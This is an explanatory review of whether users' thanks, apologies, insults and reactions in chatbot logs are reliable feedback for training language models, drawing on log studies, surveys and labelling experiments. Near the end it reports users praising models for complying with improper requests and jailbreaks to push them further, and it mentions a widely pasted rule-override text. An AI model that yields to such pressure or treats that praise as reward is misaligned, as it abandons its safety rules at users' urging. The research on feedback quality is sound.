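# Politeness, gratitude and reflexive reactions as noise in training AI on user feedback

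## How user feedback becomes training data, and why people thank a machine

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Meta AI run on large language models, programs that produce text by predicting what comes next. Developers first train a model on a very large body of text, then adjust it so that its answers suit its users. To do this, they need to know which answers people found good. The established method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, relies on paid annotators who compare answers. A cheaper source is the deployment log, the stored record of users' conversations with a released model, including any buttons they tapped.

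Many reactions in a deployment log are social signals: thanks, apologies, greetings, insults and habitual taps. People produce them for social or emotional reasons, and they may not reflect the quality of the answer. A developer who counts every thank-you as praise will mark some bad answers as good. These mistakes are noise if they fall at random and bias if they favour certain kinds of answer.

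### From a thank-you to a trained model

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a spreadsheet formula that adds up March sales. The chatbot's formula counts only dates before 31 March, so it leaves out the last day. The user pastes it in, sees a plausible total, types "ok thank you!" and closes the window.

This user gave no explicit feedback, which means a deliberate rating such as a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down or a heart. The thank-you is implicit feedback, which means evidence about an answer inferred from ordinary behaviour, such as rephrasing a request, copying a passage or leaving the conversation. Researchers use these terms differently. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls hearts implicit, while *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) calls a typed thank-you an explicit cue.

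Before anyone can train on a user's message, they have to turn it into a label. The crudest way is to look for keywords. *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (Hao, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that adds as much as 1.0 to a reward when the user's next message contains a word such as "thanks", and subtracts 1.0 for a word such as "incorrect". The system shrinks the reward when the new message has little in common with the previous request. It uses the result only to decide which of the user's stored preferences to look up, and leaves the language model unchanged.

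A second way is to have another language model read the conversation. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a prompt with five categories of reaction, four of them negative, and its example of positive feedback is "Thank you". A model following that prompt would label the March formula a success. The labelling prompt in *WildReward* (2026) handles lukewarm messages more carefully. It treats "Okay, next question" as neutral, but lets the labelling model check the answer and raise or lower the label. Under a rule like that, the label for an ambiguous message depends on whether the labelling model notices the missing day.

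Developers can train a chat model directly on the labelled answers by having it imitate the ones marked positive. They can also first train a reward model to predict how good people will find an answer, then use its scores to train the chat model. This helps because the reward model can score answers no user has seen.

One type of reward model is a binary classifier, which estimates the probability of a particular reaction. Han and colleagues built one at Meta from the hearts, or "Love" reactions, that users can attach to a Meta AI message. They labelled each answer 1 if it had received a heart and 0 if it had not. Only about one message in a thousand had received one, so they raised the share of hearted examples to 10 percent in a training set of one million. The classifier, a Llama 3 model with eight billion parameters, took as input up to ten turns of conversation, the latest request and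 the answer, and estimated the probability of a heart. The more probability it assigned to the wrong label, the more training penalised it.

A 0 in such data means only that the user didn't tap the heart. They may have disliked the answer, or they may have liked it but never tap hearts. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) distinguishes these cases by treating an observed reaction, such as copying an answer, as dependent on both the user's hidden preference and whether they respond. If a developer used thanks instead of hearts, the March formula would be recorded as a 1.

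The other common type is a preference model, which learns from choices between two answers to the same prompt. It gives each answer a score and turns the difference between the scores into a probability, using a formula known as the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\left(r(x,\,y_1) - r(x,\,y_2)\right)}}$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y*₁ and *y*₂ are the two answers, *r* is the score, and the left-hand side is the probability that a person prefers the first answer. Equal scores give a probability of one half. If the first answer scores one point higher, the probability is about 73 percent, and if it scores two points higher, about 88 percent. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made probable. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so anything that raises both by the same amount doesn't change it.

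A deployment log usually holds one answer per request, so developers have to get pairs of answers from somewhere else. Han and colleagues trained a separate model of helpfulness on pairs that expert annotators had judged. Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggest pairing the answers given before and after a user rephrases a request, assuming the second is better. The user with the March formula never rephrased anything, so to use that conversation, a developer would have to pair the thanked answer with some alternative and label the thanked one as better.

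The reward model then trains the chat model. In Meta's version, the chat model, a Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, produced four answers to each prompt. The reward model scored them, and training shifted the chat model towards the selected one, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. Han and colleagues repeated this for about 10,000 steps. They gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7, safety 0.3, and hearts either 0.1 or 0.3.

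One mislabelled formula has almost no effect in a process of this size, but the errors matter if thousands of users say thank you before testing the answers they get. A reward model trained on those conversations predicts thanks, so it scores an answer that looks finished as highly as one that works. It also gives high scores to anything else that tends to precede a friendly reaction, which in Meta's case came to include affectionate goodbyes.

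### Thanks as a way of leaving

People have to end a conversation together, and thanking each other is one way to do it. The sociologists Schegloff and Sacks, in *Opening up Closings* (1973), worked out how this happens from recordings of ordinary American talk. Whenever one speaker finishes, another may begin, so taking turns never ends the talk by itself. A speaker who just falls silent seems angry or brusque. So people exchange a pair of remarks, typically "bye" and "bye", and the second "bye" shows that the other speaker has understood and agrees to stop. They often lead up to this with a bare "O.K.", which adds nothing to the topic and gives the other person a last chance to bring something up.

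"Thank you" can be one half of the final pair, but Schegloff and Sacks point out that because it has other uses, the words alone do not settle whether the speaker is closing. In one of their transcripts, a caller asks what something would cost and hears that it is probably about twenty-five dollars. She says "Oh boy", laughs, and continues, "Okay, thank you." It would be odd to read that as approval of the price. A moment later, after an "oh by the way", she separately praises something specific, the station's new programming.

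"Ok thank you!" has the same structure as the caller's line. In a chat log it is a closing turn, a message that winds up the conversation. Schegloff and Sacks observe that when someone has started a conversation to deal with one matter, their move to close it can itself show that the matter is settled to their satisfaction, and a reluctance to close may show the opposite. The thank-you is therefore fair evidence that the user with the March formula left satisfied, as they probably did, but it is poor evidence about the formula itself.

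Some people end conversations with a chatbot politely, even though it won't take offence if they just leave. They do this with buttons as well as words. Han and colleagues noticed that Meta's users often tapped a heart to end a conversation on a warm note.

### Are people polite to computers?

Two studies in Nass, Moon and Carney (1999), *Are people polite to computers?*, suggested that people are polite to machines without meaning to be. People give a kinder answer to someone who asks "how did I do?" than to a third party who asks how that person did. To test whether people treat computers the same way, the researchers had 30 people work with a text-based computer and then rate its performance. One group answered on the same computer, another on an identical computer elsewhere, and a third on paper. Those who answered on the same computer gave more positive ratings, and their ratings varied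 less from person to person. A second study, with 30 people and computers that used a voice, found the same result.

The experiment used a deliberately impersonal computer that had no face and never called itself "I". Heyselaar, who repeated the experiment from the original scripts in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (2023), reports that the computer presented 20 facts about American culture, gave a 12-question test, told every participant that they had got the same eight questions right, and praised its own teaching. Participants then rated the sessions on adjectives such as "helpful" and "friendly". Heyselaar gives the average ratings from the experiment as first published in 1994 as 5.6 when participants answered on the same computer and 4.5 when they answered on the other one, with ten people in each group. The finding became a foundation of the theory that computers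 are social actors (CASA), which holds that people apply social rules to computers automatically, whatever their age or experience.

Heyselaar repeated the two computer conditions with 132 participants, mostly students in their early twenties, and the difference disappeared, with both groups giving an average rating of 5.7. The same-computer group's ratings were also no more uniform than the other group's. She attributes the original effect to the novelty of the technology, because a computer that made any kind of social gesture was new to people in the early 1990s and no longer is.

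The replication is much larger than the original and deserves more weight as evidence about young adults using desktop computers. However, Heyselaar notes that people now tend to assume that computers share data, so participants may have felt that the first machine would have access to what they told the second, and been polite to both. The averages fit that explanation, since 5.7 is close to the polite score of the 1990s and well above the frank one, although a comparison across thirty years and two countries is weak evidence. Age may also matter. A later preprint, *Generational differences in the strength of the CASA effect*, reports no effect in adults aged 18 to 29 but finds it still present in older people, particularly those between 43 and 51.

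According to Heyselaar, the effect should persist wherever the technology is still new. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* predicts, but does not test, that it will hold for chatbots, both because they are new and because they give stronger social cues than desktop computers. In the closest experiment, *Media Equation Revisited*, 63 people talked for ten minutes with an animated character called Max and then rated him. The way they were asked for the rating affected how politely they rated him.

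A thumbs-up button sits in the same window as the answer it rates, so chatbot users are always in the position of the participants in the original experiment who filled in the questionnaire on the computer that had taught them. If courtesy raises ratings in that position, it inflates explicit feedback as well as prompting typed thanks.

### What a thank-you can mean

At least four motives can put the same two words into a log, and they differ in what the words depend on.

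When people thank a chatbot out of habit, the thanks depend on the person. Šekrst and Karlić (2026), in *How to Do Things with Prompts*, examined 2,000 messages to ChatGPT and interpreted the greetings, thanks and sign-offs as customs carried over from human conversation. They inferred this from the messages and did not ask the users. Differences between people also suggest habit. Elsweiler, Elsweiler and Ziegner (2026), in *Cooking Up Politeness in Human-AI Information Seeking Dialogue*, analysed 30 conversations in which people cooked from a recipe with the help of a chat assistant. One participant constantly thanked and complimented the assistant and even apologised to it. Sixteen others rarely did such things and typed messages like "next". The assistant was equally passive with all of them, so much of the contrast must come from the people.

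Users say closing words, such as thanks, when they are ready to leave. Feedback can also reflect the user's mood, which depends on their day or on the warmth of the whole exchange. There is little direct evidence for this effect of mood, but Meta's heart reactions clustered in conversations about personal writing, recommendations and emotional attachment to the AI, which may be a sign of it.

Only real approval depends on the answer, and it depends on how the user saw that answer. A user can sincerely admire a formula that is wrong. A user can also have several motives at once. The user with the March sales may have been brought up to say thank you, about to leave, and pleased with the total.

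Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue for taking thanks at face value. In conversation, people nod, say "yeah" or object rather than give scores, and their partners learn from these reactions. On this view, thanking a chatbot is the same kind of natural feedback, with the advantage that it comes from the person who needed the answer. The researchers trained three small models on 8,448 answers that had drawn positive reactions, and a human judge preferred the trained models to the untrained versions in 69, 81.5 and 77 percent of comparisons. But the untrained versions had never learned to hold a conversation, so training on almost any decent set of chat answers might have produced much of that gain. The positive category also combined thanks with remarks like "that's correct", so the effect of thanks alone is unknown.

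The opposing view is that thanks are etiquette. A chatbot has no feelings or standing to protect, as Šekrst and Karlić note, so politeness towards it doesn't help get the task done and reflects the speaker's upbringing more than the quality of the reply. Researchers have begun to include this kind of politeness in simulated users. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) includes a "polite complaint", in which the simulated user says thanks and then asks for the same thing again in other words.

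These positions are less opposed than they sound, because thanks can be mostly etiquette and still be useful for training if people thank the chatbot more often after good answers than after bad ones. A developer therefore needs to know the signal rate, the probability that users give a positive signal, measured separately for good and bad answers. For the March formula, the two rates may be nearly equal, because a user who has not yet checked the total has as much reason to thank the chatbot for the wrong formula as for the right one.

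## How often users thank, apologise, swear and tap a button

Comparing how often good and bad answers draw thanks requires knowing how often users thank chatbots overall, and that rate depends on whether it is measured per message, per conversation or per user. Someone who sends a chatbot 200 messages in 40 conversations and thanks it once does so in 0.5 percent of their messages and 2.5 percent of their conversations, but could truthfully say in a survey that they thank chatbots.

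A developer should count thanks, apologies, insults and taps per message, per conversation and per user. They should also measure how many conversations end without any reaction and what share of each reaction comes from a few very expressive users. Log studies mostly give figures per message or per conversation, while surveys give them per person.

### What the logs contain

Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, classified users' tone in 249,834 conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. They were a random sample of consumer conversations on the Claude website between 25 April and 9 May 2026, excluding Anthropic's agent products such as Claude Code. Anthropic's analysis tool, Clio, had a language model read each conversation and choose one of five labels for the user's tone. The researchers wrote the questions for the model but never saw the conversations.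 The model rated 81.5 percent of conversations blunt, 11.6 percent neutral, 5.6 percent polite, 0.9 percent rude and 0.4 percent deferential.

"Blunt" means bare requests, like search engine queries, with no softening words and no acknowledgement of the answers. Because each conversation got a single label, a user who typed nineteen bare commands and then "thanks" might have been labelled either blunt or polite. The share of conversations containing a thank-you could therefore be higher than 5.6 percent. The accuracy of the labels is also uncertain, because the team tested each question on only ten public conversations and reworded it until all ten matched human judgement. Anthropic had already removed conversations that broke its usage policies, and these may have included some of the rudest, though they made up fewer than 5 percent of the total.

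Even so, few users turn hostile when a conversation goes wrong. Some friction, such as a wrong answer or a misunderstanding, occurred in 49.7 percent of the conversations, and in 78.7 percent of those the user tried to fix it, for example by correcting the model or supplying missing material.

For *WildReward*, researchers had a language model sort 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, by what they expressed about the previous answer. The model classed 82 percent as neutral, 17 percent as negative and 1 percent as positive. The negative messages were complaints, such as pointing out an error, and were not necessarily rude. The researchers read 200 of the messages themselves and found that 86 percent of the neutral ones were new requests unrelated to the previous answer. Together, these figures imply that about seven in ten follow-ups contain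 no reaction to the answer. Complaints outnumber praise by 17 to 1, so a developer who trains on thanks relies on the rarest kind of typed feedback. However, WildChat's users may not be typical, and Shao and colleagues caution that the collection over-represents some groups.

The largest count of insults comes from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a dataset of 2023 conversations from a free website where people tried out and compared models. Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, searched its 1.5 million English user messages for hostile wording and combined the results with those of an automatic content filter. The two methods flagged about 5 percent of messages, but the filter also caught sexual and violent content that was not hostile to the assistant. Counting only the filter's harassment and hate flags alongside the word search reduced the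 share to 3.0 percent. After correcting for false alarms, the researchers estimated that users mistreated the assistant in 0.90 percent of messages. Mistreatment here includes more than insults, because about half of the genuine cases found by the word search were attempts to pressure the model into breaking its rules or producing sexual content.

Zeng and colleagues warn against treating these rates as typical of ordinary products, since many visitors had come to test the models. In their comparison of models, the share of conversations with user harassment ranged from 0.54 percent for an early Claude model to 7.21 percent for FastChat-T5, a small open model. Most of this difference was already present in users' first messages, before the model had answered, so it mainly reflects which users each model attracted. A developer therefore can't safely assume that rates from a product with a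 different audience apply to their own.

Rates also change during a conversation. In the same 2023 data, Schneider, Casanova Flores and Kranz (2024), in *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations*, found that thanks typically came in the last message. Their frequency rose from the first message to the second and again by the fourth, then levelled off. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026), which sorted ChatGPT messages by purpose, also describes thanks, such as "ok thank you!", as often closing a successful exchange. In Zeng and colleagues' data, insults and threats became more frequent over a session, while attempts to override the model's rules came mostly in the opening message.

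Some messages in a log come from scripts, and these are unlikely to include thanks. Schneider and colleagues removed conversations that looked automated, mostly because their opening prompts repeated each other, which cut the English part of the dataset from 777,000 conversations to 295,000. If every thank-you came from the remaining conversations, keeping the others in would understate the share of conversations in which people thanked the model by a factor of about 2.6.

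Apologies have received less attention. Schneider and colleagues counted words such as "sorry" and found that the models apologised frequently and users less often. Shao and colleagues' "deferential" label, for users who apologise or hedge to excess, applied to 0.4 percent of conversations. An occasional "sorry, I meant April" would probably not have qualified, so light apologies may be more common.

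### What people report about themselves

Surveys suggest much more courtesy. Moore (2026), in *70% of Brits say please or thank you when speaking to AI*, reported in November that some Britons also apologise. An earlier survey found that 71 percent of AI users in the UK and 67 percent in the US were polite to AI. Novyny.LIVE's *Afraid of a machine uprising* gives that survey's samples as 518 and 510 people.

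These questions combine "please" and "thank you", which differ greatly in value as feedback. A user types "please" with the request, before there is an answer to judge, so only "thank you" can be a reaction to the answer. Thanks are less common when surveys ask about the two separately. heise online's *Men insult AI bots* reported a German poll by the industry association Bitkom in which 45 percent said they write "please" and 29 percent said they often write "thank you".

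The greeting-card company Moonpig asked 1,500 British adults about saying thanks, and 23 percent said they thank tools such as ChatGPT, according to IT Brief UK's *Britons now thank AI & satnavs more than colleagues* (2026). Because the poll covered adults in general, any who never used a chatbot would have lowered that figure. Slightly more, 27 percent, said they thank their satnav, which is a good sign of habit because a satnav cannot use the thanks.

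Talker Research polled 2,000 American office workers who use AI and found that 86 percent say please and thank you to it, but only 27 percent do so every time. YouGov found that 35 percent of its American respondents always or often use such phrases with assistants like ChatGPT or Alexa, and 26 percent never do.

Cawley (2026), in *Don't get irrit-AI-ted*, reported that a third of American chatbot users had sworn at or insulted their chatbots. This widely reported figure often appears alongside survey results, but it comes from logs studied by Searchable, an analytics company. 24 Канал's *Величезна кількість людей ображає ШІ*, a Ukrainian news report, says the data consisted of 8 million messages that people sent to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude between September 2025 and September 2026. It is unclear how Searchable obtained the messages, so the people who sent them may not represent Americans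 in general. A passage quoted in NEWStalk 870's *Are you mean to your AI chatbot?* puts the share at 33 percent of users in a year, and the rate at 19.1 derogatory words in every 10,000.

Users' reports of their own swearing depend heavily on the question asked. In a survey covered by TechRadar's *I almost always say thanks to ChatGPT*, nearly 70 percent of users said they had sworn at chatbots, which may have included customer-service bots. In Talker Research's *48 of americans think you should speak politely to ai*, a 2024 survey of 2,000 people, only 7 percent described their approach as "sometimes impolite". Someone who had sworn at a chatbot once could truthfully say so in the first survey and still not choose "sometimes impolite" in the second.

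### Why the surveys and the logs disagree

Much of the gap is the difference between "ever" and "per message". If a user says thank you in a proportion *p* of messages, independently each time, the probability that they have done so at least once after *n* messages is:

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

With *p* at 1 percent, this reaches 70 percent after about 120 messages, which a regular user might send in a few weeks. By the same calculation, if users each send 1,000 messages a year and swear in one message in 2,500, a third of them will swear at least once that year. Real users differ, but the example shows that many people can share a habit that appears in very few logged messages.

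This does not explain YouGov's result, because its respondents were describing how often they are polite. If the 35 percent who said they are "always or often" polite had as many conversations as everyone else and were polite in only half of them, that alone would make more than 17 percent of conversations polite. Shao and colleagues found 6 percent, including the deferential ones. Differences in how often people use AI can't explain the gap either, since YouGov found frequent users more likely to be polite than occasional users.

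Several explanations remain. People may remember themselves as more courteous than they are, or give the answer that sounds better. Clio gives each conversation a single label, which may miss a "thanks" at the end of a blunt one. The samples also differ, because YouGov asked Americans about voice assistants as well as chatbots, while the Claude sample was international and contained only typed conversations from one company's website. No study has yet asked people about their manners and then checked their logs, which would show how much each explanation contributes.

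Silence widens the gap further, because a survey can ask everyone but a log records only what people type. Many users leave as soon as they have what they need. The English conversations that Zeng and colleagues studied averaged 1.9 user messages, so a large share must have ended after the first answer, with no typed reaction to it. Unhappy users leave too, so a conversation that ends without comment may have gone very well or very badly. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* found that messages expressing frustration were among the strongest signs that a user would not continue. If someone gives up and opens a new chat, Shao and colleagues' method doesn't connect the two conversations.

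### A million messages and a few habitual thankers

If 1 percent of follow-up messages are positive, as in *WildReward*, a developer with a million follow-ups has at most 10,000 thanks, since some of the positive messages will be remarks like "that's correct". If the million includes opening messages, and the conversations are as short as those in the 2023 data, only about 480,000 are follow-ups, and the maximum drops to 4,800.

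Suppose the million follow-ups came from 50,000 users who sent 20 each, and all 10,000 positive messages were thanks. Suppose also that 2% of the users are habitual thankers, like the cook in Elsweiler and colleagues' study who constantly thanked the assistant, and that they say thank you in two out of five messages. The other users would then say it about once in 500 messages.

| Group | Users | Messages | Thanks | Share of thanks |
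|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Habitual thankers | 1,000 | 20,000 | 8,000 | 80% |
| Everyone else | 49,000 | 980,000 | 2,000 | 20% |

The overall rate is still 1 percent, so the developer would see nothing unusual in the total. But four-fifths of the positive examples now reflect the tasks, language and tastes of 2 percent of users. If those users thank the chatbot whatever it gives them, the developer can also learn almost nothing from their 8,000 thanks about which answers were good.

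The problem shows up when you count how many different users said thank you. If all 50,000 users had the same 1 percent chance of saying it in any message, about 9,100 of them would have thanked the chatbot at least once in their 20 messages. In the example, no more than 3,000 did. A developer can run the same check on a real log with user identifiers by comparing the number of users who thanked the chatbot with the number expected if all users were equally likely to do so.

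The group sizes in this example are invented, but Searchable's figures suggest that swearing may be similarly concentrated. About one word in 520 was derogatory. If messages average 20 words, that is one every 26 messages, and if all users swore at the same rate, nearly everyone who sent 100 messages would have used one. Yet two-thirds of users never swore at or insulted a chatbot all year. Either a minority swears a lot, or many of the words were not aimed at the chatbot. The second explanation is plausible because when Zeng and colleagues checked a sample of messages flagged for profanity, only 11.5 percent were real abuse of the assistant, and the rest included fiction and quoted text.

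Repetition can inflate a count in the same way. In Zeng and colleagues' data, 37 percent of the flagged messages were exact copies of earlier flagged ones, and one well-known text for overriding a model's rules appeared 191 times. The researchers had no user identifiers, so they could not tell whether many people had pasted it or a few had pasted it repeatedly.

### Who reacts and who stays silent

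Men appear to be ruder to chatbots than women. Searchable found that men use 33 percent more derogatory language, and in the Bitkom poll 9 percent of men and 3 percent of women reported insulting chatbots. The Taiwanese news report *近三分之一美國用戶罵 AI 機器人 Anthropic 新規遏止惡意行為* (葉, 2026) says that Searchable's users aged 35 to 44 swore more than those aged 18 to 24. This fits YouGov's finding that younger American adults are more likely to say please and thank you. YouGov also found courtesy more common among Democrats, people with management responsibilities (49 percent) and those who think of AI as a personal assistant (55 percent).

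There is much less evidence on language and culture. Zeng and colleagues and Schneider and colleagues studied only English conversations, and Searchable studied only American users. The German and American polls asked different questions, so the difference between 29 percent and 35 percent is not evidence about national manners. Shao and colleagues recorded the country, language and task of each conversation but published tone only for the whole sample. Clio cross-tabulates its labels, so the data for comparing politeness between countries, or between coding and personal advice, probably already exist.

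None of these studies examined which users tap rating buttons, and they may not be the same users who type thanks. Taps can be even rarer than typed thanks. Meta's users left a heart on only about one message in a thousand. To learn who taps, a developer has to use their own log to estimate the propensity, the probability that a user gives any feedback on a particular answer, for different groups of users and kinds of task.

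Selection bias distorts feedback data when some users, topics or moments produce feedback much more often than others. YouGov's figures suggest that managers thank chatbots more often than their staff do. If so, answers to managers' requests will be overrepresented among the thanked answers, even if the chatbot serves both groups equally well.

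## Deciding what a thank-you or an insult says about the answer

Even when a user reacts in words, the developer has to work out what those words indicate about the answer. A labelling model may misread the message, for example by taking a new question for a complaint. Or it may read the message correctly, but the user may be wrong about the answer, as with the March formula.

Researchers usually test a model's labels by comparing them with the labels that people give to the same messages. This shows when the model has misread a message, but not when the user was wrong about the answer. For example, a model and a human reader can agree that "thank you" is positive feedback even when the user is thanking the AI for an incorrect formula.

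### Five kinds of reaction

Don-Yehiya and colleagues sort users' reactions into five categories:

- repeating or rephrasing the request
- pointing out an error and explaining it
- pointing out an error without explaining it
- asking for clarification
- positive feedback

They wanted categories that a reader could find in the text without guessing at the user's state of mind, and they observe that vocabulary alone, such as "ty", "great!" or "that's correct", is usually enough to identify positive feedback. Social signals enter the positive category because "ty" counts for as much as "that's correct".

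To test how well a language model could apply the scheme, one of the researchers read 300 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, discarded those that were offensive or not in English, and marked 101 pieces of feedback in the remaining 223. Only nine were positive. The team then gave the conversations to Mixtral, an open language model, with their labelling prompt. It marked 134 pieces of feedback, 58 of which matched the researcher's. Its precision (the share of its findings that were right) was 0.43, and its recall (the share of the real feedback that it found) was 0.58. When the category also had to be right, precision fell to 0.28 and recall to 0.38.

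The test was strict, since a match counted only if Mixtral's text lay inside the passage the researcher had marked and was at least half as long. Some of the errors were also debatable. After a chatbot explained how it worked, one user asked "Can I make you on my own computer?", which Mixtral labeled a request for clarification and the researcher labeled a new question. People disagree about such cases too. Two annotators' agreement on which messages contained feedback was 0.65 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Still, Don-Yehiya and colleagues then extracted 173,859 pieces of feedback from the full dataset, and at a precision of 0.43, about 99,000 of those would fail the same test.

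None of these figures is specific to thanks. When Mixtral found real feedback, it never confused praise with complaint. That is encouraging, but nine positive examples are too few to show how reliably it finds praise. A labeller that misses 30 percent of praise would still have about a 4 percent chance of finding all nine. A developer who wants to test labels for praise needs perhaps a hundred examples. If 1 percent of follow-ups are positive, as in *WildReward*, that would take a random sample of about 10,000 follow-ups, so it is better to search for likely praise and add a random sample to find praise the search misses.

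Labelling is harder when the model has to judge every turn of a long conversation. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled every follow-up message in 109 conversations by hand, using the same five categories, and tested GPT-4o-mini on them. With the original prompt, the model found 27 percent of the messages that contained feedback. A new prompt with worked examples raised this to 36 percent, but precision dropped from 76 to 61 percent. A developer who relies on such a labeller will miss many complaints.

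### Gratitude as a criterion of satisfaction

A longer checklist does not prevent polite thanks from counting as satisfaction with the answer. In *WildFeedback*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 check each user message in 148,715 ChatGPT conversations for nine signs of satisfaction and nine of dissatisfaction. The first sign of satisfaction is gratitude, defined as thanking or complimenting the chatbot for its responses. Another is "positive closure", meaning that the user ends the conversation on a positive note without asking for anything more. A user who types "thanks, bye" therefore shows two signs of satisfaction without mentioning the answer.

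The checklist has some basis in evidence. Shi and colleagues adapted it from SPUR, an earlier system that used GPT-4 to derive the criteria from conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Gratitude is presumably on the list because it tended to accompany a thumbs-up. But the same courteous people may do both, so thanks and a thumbs-up can occur together even if neither depends on the quality of the answer.

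In a test on 50 conversations, GPT-4 used the checklist to identify satisfaction about as consistently as people did. Its agreement with human annotators had a kappa of 0.69, compared with 0.70 between the annotators. Its precision and recall were both around 73 percent. If that precision held for the whole collection, about 2,200 of the 8,186 messages it marked as satisfied were marked wrongly. For dissatisfaction, its precision was 83 percent, but it found only 48 percent of the cases.

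The checklist allows several labels per message. GPT-4 can mark "thanks, but line 3 still fails" as both grateful and dissatisfied, whereas a scheme with one label per message would lose one of the two. Liu and colleagues found this problem in about 1 percent of the messages they read, such as one that began "Good answer" and then asked the model to continue from step 17. But the labels don't show which of them concerns the answer, so the developer still needs a rule for messages marked both grateful and dissatisfied.

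A different approach, used in customer service, is to score the whole conversation. In *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings*, Hong and Potteiger (2026) used GPT-4.1 to score 8,880 support sessions at a consumer-goods company from 1 to 5. They prompted the model to give most weight to the customer's mood at the end, so a session that opens angrily but closes with "genuine thanks" scores 4 or 5. This is reasonable for predicting satisfaction surveys, which customers fill in after the conversation, but much less suitable for training. If a chatbot gives two wrong answers and then a right one, a high score for the session rewards all three. The prompt also leaves the model to judge whether thanks are genuine, with no test for doing so.

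Hong and Potteiger asked a model for separate scores for the agent's conduct, the outcome, the product and the customer's effort. They specified that a warm agent who leaves the problem unsolved should score low on outcome. In practice the scores were still highly correlated, at 0.94 between overall satisfaction and outcome and 0.84 between conduct and outcome. This may be because real conversations that go well tend to go well in every respect, but the model may also have made the scores consistent with each other because it filled them all in at once.

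The model's overall score had a correlation of 0.65 with customers' ratings across the 385 sessions that had both. Hong and Potteiger, whose company's platform produced the scores, read all 83 sessions in which the two differed by at least two points. In 23 of them, the model had overrated a polished, courteous assistant that had not finished the customer's task. One customer asked where to buy a 1.8 kg pack, but the assistant kept offering general guidance. The model predicted a 4, and the customer gave a 1. The assistant's politeness, as well as the customer's, can therefore mislead a labeller into thinking the customer was satisfied.

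Developers write more bluntly, and a labeller can misread their messages for other reasons. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied 372 Google programmers who used a coding assistant. Gemini 1.5 Flash rated the sentiment of each follow-up message on a five-point scale from extremely negative to extremely positive, and the researchers treated the rating as a judgement of the preceding answer. Around 7 percent of all messages were negative and 1 percent positive. At first, the model often classed pasted error messages as negative because they are full of words like "failed". The researchers fixed this by having a model extract the programmer's own words and rating only those.

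Two of the researchers then labelled 50 messages from each category in context. The model's labels matched theirs in 85 percent of negative cases but only 69 percent of positive ones. Sentiment also covers more than feedback. One of the messages rated extremely positive begins "Thanks, that fixed the build error", and it is useful because the user reports that the fix worked. A message containing only "Thanks, you're amazing!!!" might be rated just as highly.

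### Whether thanks follow good answers

Some evidence links thanks to good answers. In *Learning to Live with AI*, Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied the complete ChatGPT histories of 36 American undergraduates, totalling 10,536 messages. They describe gratitude as often appearing at the end of a successful exchange. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (Ammari, Chen and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper on the same histories, gives an example. A student asked how many of four statements about automata (simple models of computation) were true. ChatGPT marked three as true but gave the total as two. When the student objected, ChatGPT apologised and corrected the total to three, and the student wrote "okay thank you" and moved on.

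The thanks in this example followed a correct answer, and the student had checked the count. But the answer one turn earlier was wrong, so a developer who credits the thanks to the whole conversation will reward the error along with the correction.

Nam and colleagues found that, among the 32 typed messages that had both a clear sentiment and a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, sentiment and rating were associated more strongly than chance would explain. This supports treating sentiment as a sign of satisfaction, but the sample is small, and a user's mood could have produced both.

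Continued use of a chatbot might seem a more independent test. Ammari and colleagues predicted how much each student would use ChatGPT in a given week from the kinds of messages in the previous week. An increase of one standard deviation in frustrated messages predicted about 12 fewer interactions the following week, with the other kinds held constant. They do not list gratitude among the significant predictors.

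This is weak evidence against treating thanks as a sign of a good answer. A revised version of the 2026 paper reports only 31 uses of "thank you" or "thanks" in the whole collection, so most weeks contained none and the analysis had little chance of detecting an effect. Continued use is also a poor measure of quality. The strongest predictor of more use was ChatGPT apologising, which it mostly did after getting something wrong. Ammari and colleagues argue that students value having a mistake acknowledged and repaired. Students with a demanding assignment may also have sent more messages, met more errors and come back the next week because the assignment wasn't finished. Among the Google programmers, the correlation between average sentiment and returning to the tool was 0.15, which accounts for about 2 percent of the variation.

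Liu and colleagues provide the most troubling evidence, which comes from the requests that led users to praise an answer. They drew three samples of 1,000 requests from each of two collections, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat: requests that drew praise, requests that drew complaints, and requests chosen at random. They then scored the toxicity of each request with Perspective API, an automatic tool. The requests that drew praise were slightly more toxic than the others in both collections. When the researchers read examples, they found that users tended to praise a model for complying with improper requests instead of refusing them.

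Liu and colleagues scored the quality of requests in both collections, using criteria such as specificity and complexity. In WildChat, where people mostly used ChatGPT for everyday tasks, the requests that drew praise scored highest of the three groups. The researchers suggest that users were praising good answers to concrete, difficult questions. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, where many people came to test models, the requests that drew praise scored lowest. Many were jailbreaks, attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules, and users praised the model to encourage it to go further.

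Praise of this kind is a tactic, and a developer should not train a model to produce more answers like the one praised, whether the user is delighted with it or only wants the next one. The size of the problem is uncertain, because the difference in toxicity was slight, Liu and colleagues did not count the jailbreaks, and they found the praise with an imperfect labeller. But the contrast between the collections shows that praise can go with good requests in one product and bad ones in another, so a developer has to check what comes before praise in their own log before treating it as a reward.

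Users can also praise the assistant and still give it a low rating. One customer in Hong and Potteiger's data called the assistant "very helpful", gave it 1 out of 5, and explained that they had just wanted to press something. The customer's words were probably better evidence about the answer than the rating was.

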